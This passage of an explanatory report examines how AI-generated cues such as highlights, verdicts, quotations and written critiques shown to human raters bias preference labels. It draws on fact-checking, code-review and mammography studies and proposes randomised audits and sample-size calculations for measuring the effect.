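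ChatGPT provides a better-documented case of a tilt that lasted longer than its source. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for that personality happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

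The habit then spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI found many of the creatures in the model-written examples it had used to train GPT-5.5. That model's training had already begun by the time OpenAI identified the cause. This case didn't involve a cue shown to raters. OpenAI could trace the problem because its staff and users noticed the creatures and a simple word search could count them. A developer can't find reasoning errors with a word search, and raters who rely on the highlighter would be slow to notice them.

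## Choosing what to show a rater

Bias in the labels starts with what the rater sees. Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant can show raters anything from bare search results to a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers tested which parts of this output help raters and which mislead them.

### Ten versions of one screen

Jain and colleagues wanted people to check only the sentences on which the AI was unsure. The AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 of the study's 1,918 Gemini sentences. It judged 60.5% of these 280 correctly, while a majority vote of unaided people was correct on 71.3%. People could therefore improve on the AI here, but if they saw its verdicts, about two in five would be wrong.

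The researchers split raters into ten groups of about 70. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts. All the assisted groups read warnings that the material could be misleading.

Unaided raters were individually correct on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. Raters who saw the search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were correct on 73.3%. No other display made a significant difference overall, but large effects appear when the sentences are split by whether the AI's verdict was right.

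| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the others. Raters with this display were correct on 69.8% of all the sentences, so

0.605 × 86% + 0.395 × x = 69.8%

which gives an x of about 45%. Reasoning and verdicts together gained about 15 percentage points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong.

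Adding the confidence score to this display changed little. When the AI was wrong, showing a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also significantly reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell with a verdict alone and with reasoning but no verdict, though neither drop was statistically significant.

Quotations may have been safer because they can be accurate and useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Selecting them also seems to have mattered, since search results alone had almost no effect.

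The harm from verdicts with reasoning is better established than the benefit from quotations. The harm was large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The overall benefit of quotations had a p-value of 0.023, which is modest evidence because nine displays were compared with the same baseline. The finding that quotations did no harm rests on about 110 sentences. Judging by the standard errors for similar displays, the margin of error is roughly eight points either way, so a small loss is possible.

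The split also combines two kinds of AI mistake. The AI could have passed a false sentence, which is like leaving an error unmarked, or rejected a true one, which is like a false mark. Quotations could have helped with one kind of mistake and hurt with the other.

Paying raters for accuracy didn't solve the problem. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly wage if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided raters did better with the bonus than without it (67.1% versus 61.4%). But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than those who worked unaided.

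### When a verdict is worth showing

Verdicts can still raise accuracy if the AI is right often enough. If p is the share of sentences on which it is right, and raters respond as they did in the table, verdicts with reasoning beat quotations alone when

86p + 45(1 − p) > 79.3p + 64(1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 74%. The AI was right on 87.7% of the full set of sentences. At that rate the raters with verdicts would be correct about 81% of the time, which is better than with quotations but worse than the AI alone. For questions with a checkable answer, then, verdicts are most helpful where the developer has least need of a rater.

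The comparison looks better for verdicts when people are much less accurate than the AI on their own. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who saw its recommendations caught most of its mistakes but accepted some, and the correct recommendations helped them more than the wrong ones hurt.

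### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues next combined people and AI by keeping the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and using a majority vote of people for the other 280 sentences. The AI alone was correct on 87.7% of all sentences. The combined system was correct on 89.3% when the people worked unaided and 91.3% when they saw quotations.

The gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may come more from practice than from the quotations. The unaided votes came from the first round of the study, while the votes with quotations came from a later run open to everyone who had taken part before. In a final round, which drew raters for every group from the same practised pool, the combined system reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with quotations. The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences, which probably makes all of these figures slightly too high.

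By that final round, unaided raters were individually correct on 74.1% of the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer gave raters a significant advantage, and the full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. A developer who tests a cue on new raters could therefore choose one that makes the same people less accurate a few months later.

The full display also seems to have cancelled the benefit of majority voting. The combined system's results imply that majority votes were correct on about 78% of the difficult sentences when raters worked unaided, four points better than the average individual. With the full display, the figure was about 69%, no better than the average individual. We would expect this if raters made the same mistakes because they had all seen the same wrong verdicts.

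### Opposed cues

If one argument can mislead a rater, a designer might show arguments for both sides. The tenth group in the DeepMind study saw two complete AI cases, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate, each with its own quotations, reasoning and verdict. These raters showed no sign of over-reliance, but they also did no better when the AI's own verdict was right. Overall, they were correct on 64.9% of the sentences, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters, a difference that was not significant.

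Showing a rater cues both for and against a sentence can prevent over-reliance without helping the rater judge it. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 65% chance that a sentence is accurate, which is odds of about 1.86 to 1. A persuasive case against the sentence divides those odds by three, lowering the chance to 38%. An equally persuasive case in its favour multiplies the odds by three, returning the chance to 65%. Seeing both cases protects the rater from a one-sided argument, but it improves accuracy only if the true side is usually more convincing.

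The result isn't a fair test of every such design. The display had twice as much text as the next longest, and raters may have ignored it. The researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, and neither argument included a rebuttal of the other. Jain and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which debate helped judges mainly when the AI had information the judges lacked.

A related idea is to show several possible answers, which need not be opposites. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's main answer was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People tended to stick with the first answer, even when the second was correct. The lack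 of harm is only mildly reassuring, because people without help answered just 28.4% of these questions correctly, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had worse results. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. When raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, in random order and without confidence scores, the overall accuracy of three-person votes barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the items that the model answered wrongly when tested by itself, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

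People didn't weigh the candidates evenly, even with random order and hidden rankings. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16% on another about emotional understanding. Choosing a candidate at random would have been right at least a third of the time. This is probably because the wrong answers the model ranked highest also seemed best to people, which would undermine opposed cues as well. The researchers describe their comparison as observational, so differences between the conditions other than the cues may have contributed.

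### Written criticism

A written criticism gives only one side, but it shows the rater what to check. OpenAI's research on this began with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, in which William Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of a text. Some people worked alone, while others also saw up to eight model-written criticisms, which they could adopt with a click.

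To test whether the criticisms helped people find real flaws, the researchers had the writers of some summaries plant a flaw. People who saw criticisms found 45% of the planted flaws, compared with 27% for people working alone. The writers judged 71% of the flaws reported with assistance to be valid, and 73% of those reported without it, so the gain didn't come from people accepting every criticism. However, people edited only 15% of the criticisms they used. The result also doesn't separate flaws the model mentioned from flaws it missed, so people could have become worse at finding the missed ones while their total improved.

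Most of the model's criticisms were about something missing from a summary, which a highlight can't show. Many of the additional flaws were minor, though, and people rated the model-written summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average with criticisms and 5.6 without. When a rater compares two responses, many small faults that a critic finds in one could outweigh a serious fault that it misses in the other.

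The researchers also tested highlighting the passages a criticism referred to when a person clicked on it. This saved a little under a minute per task but had no effect on the number of flaws people found. Highlighting any wording that the criticism shared with the text saved almost as much time. For this task, at least, the criticisms themselves seem to have helped people find flaws, and the highlights only made the relevant passages quicker to locate.

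McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to criticize code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them, then rewarded CriticGPT for criticisms that the programmers rated highly. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the programmers OpenAI normally hired to review code.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. When reviewers started from its comments, their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own, but more than reviews by people working alone. These teams covered the serious problems more completely than people alone did, though no more completely than CriticGPT. The reviewers therefore mainly removed false criticisms, which is useful but offers little protection against unmarked errors.

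OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) said the company was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into its process for collecting human feedback. It also acknowledged that raters sometimes gave wrong labels after reading about an invented problem. In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues described OpenAI's newer code reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They wrote that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

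The newer reviewer can search a whole code base and run the code. Engineers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is evidence that many of the comments are useful, but it comes from everyday engineering work, not preference labeling. Neither publication reports how critics changed the labels or whether models trained on those labels improved.

### Which cue, and at what threshold

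The table compares the measured effects of the main cues. The effects were measured on different tasks, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. The figures for marks on images come from the British and Seattle mammography studies.

| Cue | Effect when the machine is right | Effect when it is wrong or misses something |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations | 8 points better | No clear change |
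| Marks on an image | 0.4 to 2 points better | 4 to 7 points worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 15 points better | 16 points worse |
| Opposed cues | No clear change | No clear change |
| Written criticism | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |

For factual claims, quotations without a verdict are the best starting point, especially for new raters. They slow raters down, however, and help little with errors of reasoning or tone, where there may be nothing to look up. Criticisms are more promising for missing content and faulty arguments, provided the developer tests whether raters still catch the faults that the critic overlooks. A designer who uses highlights must also decide how suspicious a passage has to be before it is marked.

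Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for a similar decision about code comments. A comment is worth showing if

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is greater than zero. Suppose a correct comment saves ten minutes, checking any comment takes one minute, and a false alarm wastes another two. The comment is then worth showing if it has more than a 25% chance of being correct.

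OpenAI set its code reviewer to make fewer comments, even though it would miss more bugs, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Makers of mammography software instead accepted many false marks to miss fewer cancers. Raters usually can't turn off highlights, but they can learn to ignore them, as many radiologists did with the software's marks.

The formula applies to one comment at a time, so it leaves out the effect on everything left unmarked. The next table shows three settings for a highlighter that checks 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are wrong. All three are invented, and the middle row is the highlighter from the earlier examples.

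| Threshold | Wrong sentences marked | Right sentences marked | Chance that a marked sentence is wrong | Chance that an unmarked sentence is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 82% | 6.3% |
| Medium | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Loose | 95 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 21% | 0.9% |

If raters catch 80% of marked errors and 35% of unmarked ones at every threshold, they catch 53 errors with the strict threshold, 71 with the medium one and 78 with the loose one, compared with 50 without highlights. On these assumptions, the loose threshold looks best.

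But raters are unlikely to respond in the same way to all three settings. At the loose setting, where four marks in five are false, they will probably dismiss more of the correct ones. If they caught only 60% of the marked errors, their total would fall to 59. They would need to catch more than about 73% to beat the medium setting. At the strict setting, the marks are nearly always right, so raters may instead come to trust the highlighter in general, even though it leaves most of the errors unmarked.

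The argument for a loose threshold is that people find it easier to reject a false mark than to notice a missing one. *EduPanel* (2026), which tested an AI judge of teaching videos, offers slight support for this. Experts who checked the judge's output caught 51% of planted false positives and 40% of planted false negatives. However, they had been asked to check each judgement, while nothing prompts a rater to check an unmarked sentence.

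Few experiments have tested where to set the threshold for showing a problem to raters. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems their critic raised, and found that when it caught more bugs, it also invented more problems. They did not know which setting would produce the best training data. In a small early test, Saunders and colleagues varied the number of criticisms people saw. People listed an average of 0.74 flaws per summary with no criticisms, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. The second four criticisms raised the count nearly as much as the first four, but the test did not check whether the flaws were real.

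A highlighter for comparing two responses may need a different threshold for each kind of error. In the earlier example, marking 80% of factual errors but only 20% of reasoning errors produced a tilt of 13.5 percentage points. If a looser threshold for reasoning errors marked 50% of them, and raters responded to the marks as before, the tilt would fall by half, to about 6.8 points. The looser threshold would also put more false marks on sound reasoning. A stricter threshold for factual errors would reduce the tilt too, but only by leaving more of those errors for raters to find themselves.

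## Choosing when the cue appears

Even an accurate highlight can do harm if a rater sees it too early. A developer can show it from the start, wait until the rater has made a first judgement, or show it only when the rater asks for it. The developer can also hide it from the first rater and use it to choose which answers a second rater should check.

### Cues from the start

Showing the cue from the start adds no steps, and raters can use it to decide where to read closely. Some newer mammography software works this way. For example, iCAD labels its PowerLook software for three-dimensional mammograms for use while radiologists read the images.

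The drawback is that the rater never forms an opinion without the highlights, so the tool can't record one. The tool should at least store exactly what it displayed, along with the highlighter's version and threshold. A developer can then find the affected labels but can't recover what the raters would have chosen on their own.

Warning raters about the cue's influence takes little effort, but a mild warning may not help much. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six analysts assigned topics to passages from school improvement plans. They agreed with a language model's choices 54.6% of the time when they worked alone and 73.4% when they saw its suggestions. When they also read a warning about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, they still agreed 71.4% of the time.

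With only six analysts, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The analysts also all worked through the three conditions in the same order, so practice may explain some of the changes. But the study found no sign that the warning made them check more carefully. They worked faster with it, at 90 words per minute compared with 71 for suggestions without a warning.

The stronger warning that Kunar and Watson tested reduced over-reliance. As Patterson and Kunar describe the result, people searched more thoroughly when they believed the software was less accurate. A firm warning is therefore worth trying, but a developer shouldn't rely on one without testing it.

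### A first judgement before the cue

The makers of early mammography software intended radiologists to read the images unaided, then look again using the software's marks, as the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record for ImageChecker confirms. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for a rival product, Second Look, states that the radiologist doesn't need to look again if there are no marks.

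According to the official documents for both products, "the potential for missed lesions is not increased" when radiologists use the software as labelled. This reasoning is sound if the first reading stays the same. If radiologists make a decision before seeing the marks, and don't withdraw a suspicion because a mark is missing, looking again can only add to the cancers they find.

Ten radiologists recorded their decisions on 3,946 mammograms before and after seeing Second Look's marks. They recommended further tests in 657 cases before seeing the marks and 677 after, so the marks led to few extra tests. The study did not test what the radiologists would have decided if they had not expected any marks.

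The same radiologists recommended further tests for 13.3% of women in the months before the study and for 16.6% in their first decisions during it. The FDA summary treats the difference as normal variation. The radiologists might also have been more cautious because they knew that researchers were recording their decisions. Either way, a first judgement made in a study or in a tool that shows cues may differ from an ordinary unaided one.

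The summary's estimate that Second Look would reduce missed cancers by at least 26.2% was also indirect, because nobody had watched radiologists use the marks on those cancers. The estimate assumed that radiologists would act on a correct mark about as often as a review panel had picked out the same cancer unaided. But the radiologists in the Nishikawa study ignored most correct marks.

Readers in the British trial also had instructions to study the films before looking at the marks. Even so, the six most discriminating readers caught fewer of the difficult cancers with CAD, which Povyakalo and colleagues point out appears to contradict the label's assurance. Anyone who took a blank printout as reassurance may not have been using the software as labelled, as the manufacturer could argue, but a developer has to plan for raters who do the same.

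Readers may also search less carefully the first time because they expect the software to catch what they miss. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites an eye-tracking experiment that supports this "safety net" explanation. In that experiment, people covered less of the image on their first look when marks would follow than when they worked without marks.

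Despite this risk, showing the marks only for a second look worked better than showing them from the start in Kunar's own experiment. Twenty volunteers judged 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. When they had to search and answer before seeing the marks, they missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. The gain was largest when the marks were in the wrong place. Some of the gain may have come from seeing every image twice. The experiment also had no separate condition without marks, so it can't show whether the volunteers searched less carefully the first time.

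### What the first judgement costs

People who have already answered may ignore a cue that arrives later. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's results from the start, while the other eight had to answer before seeing them and could then revise.

Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 65% for those who gave an answer before seeing them. On findings where experts usually agree, seeing the results early raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 91% with early results and 90% with late ones.

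The eight who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Most of the 10,560 already agreed with the AI, so a fairer measure is the share of conflicting answers they changed, which was about 5%. They had some reason to doubt the AI, since an earlier expert panel had confirmed only 52% of the findings it flagged.

Answering first didn't take longer, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who answered first found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. The groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance.

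Other experts have followed wrong advice far more often. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists abandoned a correct first impression in about a third of the readings where the advice was wrong. Making a judgement before seeing the cue therefore doesn't reliably stop a wrong cue from changing it, at least when the cue is an explicit verdict.

Requiring people to answer before they see advice is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified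 the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making an initial decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The table combines these three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| Outcome | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
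| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but participants still did much worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy did not improve, because participants did worse when the AI was right. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%.

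Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. User approval is therefore a poor guide to which order produces the best labels, although raters who dislike a step may find ways around it. The designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, which is another reason not to assume that every rater will use the first judgement as intended.

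### Keeping the first and the revised label

The best reason to ask for a first judgement may be that it leaves a record. A tool loses that record if it overwrites the first label with the revised one, so it should lock the first label before showing the cue. It should then store the cue, the revised label, the rater's identity and the time spent on each step.

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs in which response X contains a factual error and response Y an equally serious reasoning error. Before seeing any highlights, they choose X and Y 500 times each. After seeing the highlights, they switch 120 choices from X to Y and 30 from Y to X, which leaves 590 for Y and 410 for X. A developer who stored only the final labels would see a preference for Y and train a reward model on a score gap of ln(590/410), or about 0.36.

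A developer with labels from before and after the highlights appeared would see an even split at first, then four times as many switches towards Y as towards X. Experts could check a sample of the switches to find out whether the raters were correcting mistakes or following the highlighter. If the raters were mostly following the highlighter, the developer could train on the first labels.

The final count of 590 matches the 59% calculated earlier for raters who use the marks without getting worse at catching unmarked errors. Even a perfect second look can therefore leave the feedback tilted, because the highlighter still helps raters find more factual errors than reasoning errors.

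The records also show how individual raters respond to the highlights. A rater who changes their answer whenever the highlights favor a different one adds little information beyond the highlights. Never changing an answer may mean that the rater isn't reading the highlights.

However, a first label is useful only if the rater took it seriously. In another of Kunar's experiments, one condition asked volunteers for an answer before offering the marks, and one volunteer gave 82.5% of their responses in that condition in under 0.2 seconds. Response times can expose such cases, but they can't identify a rater who reads a little less carefully because they expect a cue. To measure that effect, the developer needs some raters who know that no cue will follow.

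### Marks on request

Radiologists sometimes look straight at a cancer and misjudge it, and unrequested marks can distract them with false alarms. Showing marks only on request is an attempt to solve both problems. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a Dutch workstation on which readers click a spot they find suspicious. If the software has found something there, it shows the finding's outline and a suspicion score. Readers can't display all the marks at once.

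Nine readers interpreted 120 cases with and without this system, including 40 with a cancer that the original screening had missed. Average sensitivity was 25.1% without the system and 34.8% with it, measured at thresholds where readers would recall fewer than 10% of healthy women. Reading times were similar (84.7 seconds per case without it and 85.9 with it). Most of the gain came from the five non-radiologists, whose sensitivity rose from 25.2% to 39.2%, compared with a rise from 24.9% to 29.3% for the four radiologists.

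In a later Dutch study, 12 readers interpreted 200 cases both with on-request marks and with ordinary ones, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* (2012). Sensitivity was 91% with on-request marks and 84% with ordinary marks. But only the on-request marks came with suspicion scores, which may explain some of the difference.

On-request marks can't help with a cancer that the reader hasn't noticed. This was a small problem in the first Dutch study, where readers left an average of five of the 41 correct marks unopened. *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which the problem was much larger. About 40 volunteers searched artificial images for clusters of tiny specks, and the median volunteer opened only 15 of the 36 correct marks. Sensitivity was 67.3% without the marks and 65.7% with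 them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The volunteers looked at about the same share of the image in both conditions, so the marks did not narrow their search. Du-Crow and colleagues say the volunteers may have opened fewer marks than the Dutch readers because artificial images have no anatomy to suggest where to look. That possibility is a reason not to apply the result directly to mammograms.

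On-request marks can also give false reassurance. When a click revealed no mark, the volunteers reported a target only about 1% of the time. Most of the unmarked spots they clicked were harmless, but the software had failed to mark four of the 40 targets. A volunteer who clicked on one of these four already suspected it, and the missing mark gave them a reason to drop a correct suspicion.

People may also choose not to request the marks. Volunteers in Kunar's experiment requested them on 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%.

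Cues shown on request suit claims that a rater already doubts. They are less useful for a wrong date in a fluent sentence, because the rater has no reason to click. A feedback tool should store every request, what it showed in response (even if that was nothing), and the rater's judgement before and after. The requests show where the rater had doubts before the machine pointed to anything. But raters probably ask for help more often on difficult answers, so a simple comparison of labels with and without requests would be misleading.

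### Cues that select cases for a second rater

A cue can be useful even if the first rater never sees it. Duolingo, the language-learning company, used a model this way to improve labels for short sentences in 11 languages. The labels record what a sentence implies about its speaker, such as being an adult or a vegetarian. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators made their first judgements before seeing any model output, to avoid the anchoring that Choi and colleagues and Schroeder and colleagues had found.

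The team compared the model's labels with older human labels, then had some of the sentences annotated again, choosing about twice as many disagreements as agreements. A senior expert later reviewed some of the sentences on which the new annotator and the model disagreed. If the expert was still unsure, the annotator's label stood.

This process showed that the original annotators were usually right when they applied a label, but had often applied it to only about half of the sentences where it belonged. That figure overstates how often they usually missed labels, because the team had deliberately chosen disagreements. The project also did not test the effect of this order, since no group saw the model's output from the start. Experts had used GPT-4o to help refine the guidelines, so the model could still influence annotators indirectly.

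For preference data, a developer could send a comparison to a second rater when the highlighter finds a serious fault in the response that the first rater chose. The next table shows how selection works for 100 responses with a factual error and 100 with a reasoning error. A second rater checks each response whose error the highlighter marked but the first rater missed. The highlighter and the raters perform as in the earlier examples.

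| Arrangement | Factual errors caught | Reasoning errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, no highlights | 50 | 50 |
| One rater, highlights from the start | 71 | 44 |
| Second rater, no highlights shown | 70 | 55 |
| Second rater, highlights shown | 82 | 58 |

In the third row, first raters miss 50 errors of each kind. The highlighter marks 40 of the missed factual errors and 10 of the missed reasoning errors, and second raters catch half of the marked errors. They would probably catch fewer in practice, because the first raters have already found the easier errors. Still, this arrangement catches almost as many factual errors as showing highlights from the start, without reducing the number of reasoning errors caught.

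Selection doesn't remove the tilt toward factual errors, because the highlighter still sends more of them for a second check. Selection also can't find errors that both the first rater and the highlighter miss. Gao and colleagues therefore describe their selected sentences as a difficult test set, not an unbiased sample. A developer should add some randomly chosen comparisons to those the highlighter selects.

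Showing the highlights to the second rater catches more errors but widens the gap between the two kinds again. Hiding them also avoids the ambiguity in OpenAI's experiment with "flawless" answers, because second raters can't have been persuaded by a criticism they never read.

A developer can also combine a rater's unaided judgement with the machine's, without a second rater. In the first Dutch study, researchers averaged readers' unaided scores with the software's scores for the same spots. Sensitivity rose from 25.1% to 32.9%, not significantly different from the 34.8% that readers achieved with on-request marks. For the four radiologists, averaging gave 32.7%, compared with 29.3% when they used the marks themselves. The machine's biases still affect the result, but the developer chooses how much weight to give its scores and can change that weight later.

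To keep that possible, the tool has to store the first rater's label separately from the machine's output and any second label. It should also record why it selected each comparison, because the selected ones are not typical of the rest. Where the budget allows second ratings, this is probably the safest order for preference labels, because the cue can't influence the first rater's choice.

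## Measuring the effect and correcting the labels

A tool that stores labels and highlights separately lets a developer compare the labels raters chose with and without highlights. The comparison is fair only if the highlights were assigned to items at random. If raters saw highlights mainly on long or difficult answers, any difference in the labels could come from the answers rather than the highlights.

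### A randomised audit

In a randomised audit, the tool runs the highlighter on every comparison and randomly decides for each one whether to show the marks. It logs all marks, shown or hidden. The developer can keep most of the highlighter's benefit by showing marks on, say, 80% of ordinary comparisons. The screen should state whether highlighting is on, because raters might otherwise assume that no marks means the highlighter found no problems.

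A small, randomly chosen group should work without highlights throughout, knowing that none will appear. If this group catches more errors than the other raters do when their highlights are turned off, the others have probably grown used to reading less carefully.

Ordinary work contains too few unmarked errors for an audit. In the earlier batch of 1,000 sentences, the highlighter missed only 20 errors. The audit needs 167 judgements of such errors with highlights and another 167 without, as calculated below. At one judgement per sentence, that would take over 8,000 sentences in each condition, and somebody would still have to find the errors.

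Planting known errors avoids both problems. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), researchers inserted errors into correct step-by-step solutions, then checked by hand that each solution contained exactly one. Participants had to locate the error and say what kind it was, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step. Asking for the location is useful because raters can reject a flawed response for the wrong reason. But asking also reveals that there is an error, so the tool should ask only after they have chosen.

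The audit can show the same passage in three ways.

| Passage | Highlighter off | Highlighter on, passage marked | Highlighter on, passage unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Baseline for catching errors | Help from a correct mark | Omission |
| Clean | Baseline for false reports | Commission | Reassurance |

To fill every cell, the tool has to suppress some correct marks and add some false ones, so nobody should train a model on these items. Suppressed marks are an imperfect substitute for real misses because the highlighter found those errors. The errors it really misses may be harder for people to find too, as they were in mammography. The audit should include both kinds of error, and none should be as conspicuous as the planted sentence about squirrels in the translation study.

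### Results by difficulty and skill

An average over all raters and errors can hide opposite effects. Povyakalo and colleagues report that the original analysis of the British trial found no evidence that marks affected more and less able readers differently. They found the loss among the best readers only after considering reader ability and case difficulty together.

A feedback audit can measure difficulty and rater skill as Povyakalo and colleagues did, using only judgements made with the highlighter off. For raters who judge an item both with and without highlights, the developer can subtract the number of decisions that highlights hindered from the number they aided. The developer should use half of the unaided judgements to group the raters and errors, and the other half to measure the effect. Otherwise, raters who scored well by luck will seem to get worse with highlights.

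Testing many subgroups also raises the chance of a false finding. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of people's votes between chatbot answers, uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false findings among results reported as significant to 5%. The same limit would suit a highlight audit.

### Quality checks that improve while labels get worse

Suppose that in every pair in a batch, response X has a factual error and response Y has a more serious reasoning error, so X is always the right choice. With the highlighter and raters from the earlier examples, the usual checks would give the following results.

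| Measure | Marks hidden | Marks shown |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 50% | 57.5% |
| Two raters choose the same response | 53% | 55% |
| Rater chooses the response with fewer marks, where the numbers differ | 39% | 60% |
| Rater makes the right choice | 62.5% | 52% |

Raters catch more errors because the gain on factual errors exceeds the loss on reasoning errors. They agree with one another slightly more because they all see the same marks, and they agree with the highlighter much more because they follow it. None of these measures depends on which error matters more. Even average accuracy can rise if the batch also contains enough pairs where the factual error is the serious one.

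Asking the raters wouldn't help much either. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, where suggestions inflated GPT-4's F1 score, annotators who saw them reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task but did no better on the test questions.

Developers usually test a reward model on preference labels held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test can't detect a bias that also affected the held-back labels. A reward model that had learned the highlighter's bias would score well on highlighted test pairs. The test set therefore needs labels from raters who saw no highlights, preferably with expert checks. Wu found that even on clean test pairs, accuracy can fail to reveal considerable damage.

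### How many judgements the audit needs

In the running example, raters catch 50% of errors with the highlighter off and 35% of unmarked errors with it on. The number of independent judgements needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The square bracket measures how much single yes-or-no judgements vary. With rates of 0.50 and 0.35,

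n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.15² ≈ 167

The average over all errors rises from 50% to 57.5%, which takes about 690 judgements per arm to detect. This change is half as large as the harm, and halving a difference roughly quadruples the number of judgements required. A study just large enough to detect the average benefit would therefore be more than large enough to detect the harm, if at least a quarter of its errors were unmarked and it analysed them separately.

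These figures assume that every judgement is independent, but a careful rater will do well on many items. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between raters. If each rater judges 20 items and the correlation is 0.05, the usual adjustment is

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

which raises 167 to about 325 judgements, or 17 raters in each arm.

That adjustment applies when each rater works in only one arm. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, explain why the same correlation can reduce the number of judgements needed when every rater works equally in both arms. Each rater then serves as their own comparison, and the factor becomes 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, or about 158 judgements per arm. They derived this for continuous measurements and assumed that the treatment has the same effect at every centre (here, on every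 rater). If some raters rely on highlights much more than others, the audit will need more judgements. The figure of 158 applies when highlights are randomised item by item, and the group that never sees highlights needs the larger figure.

Highlighting half of the planted errors is also more efficient. If 80% were highlighted, the audit would need about 535 independent judgements in total instead of 333.

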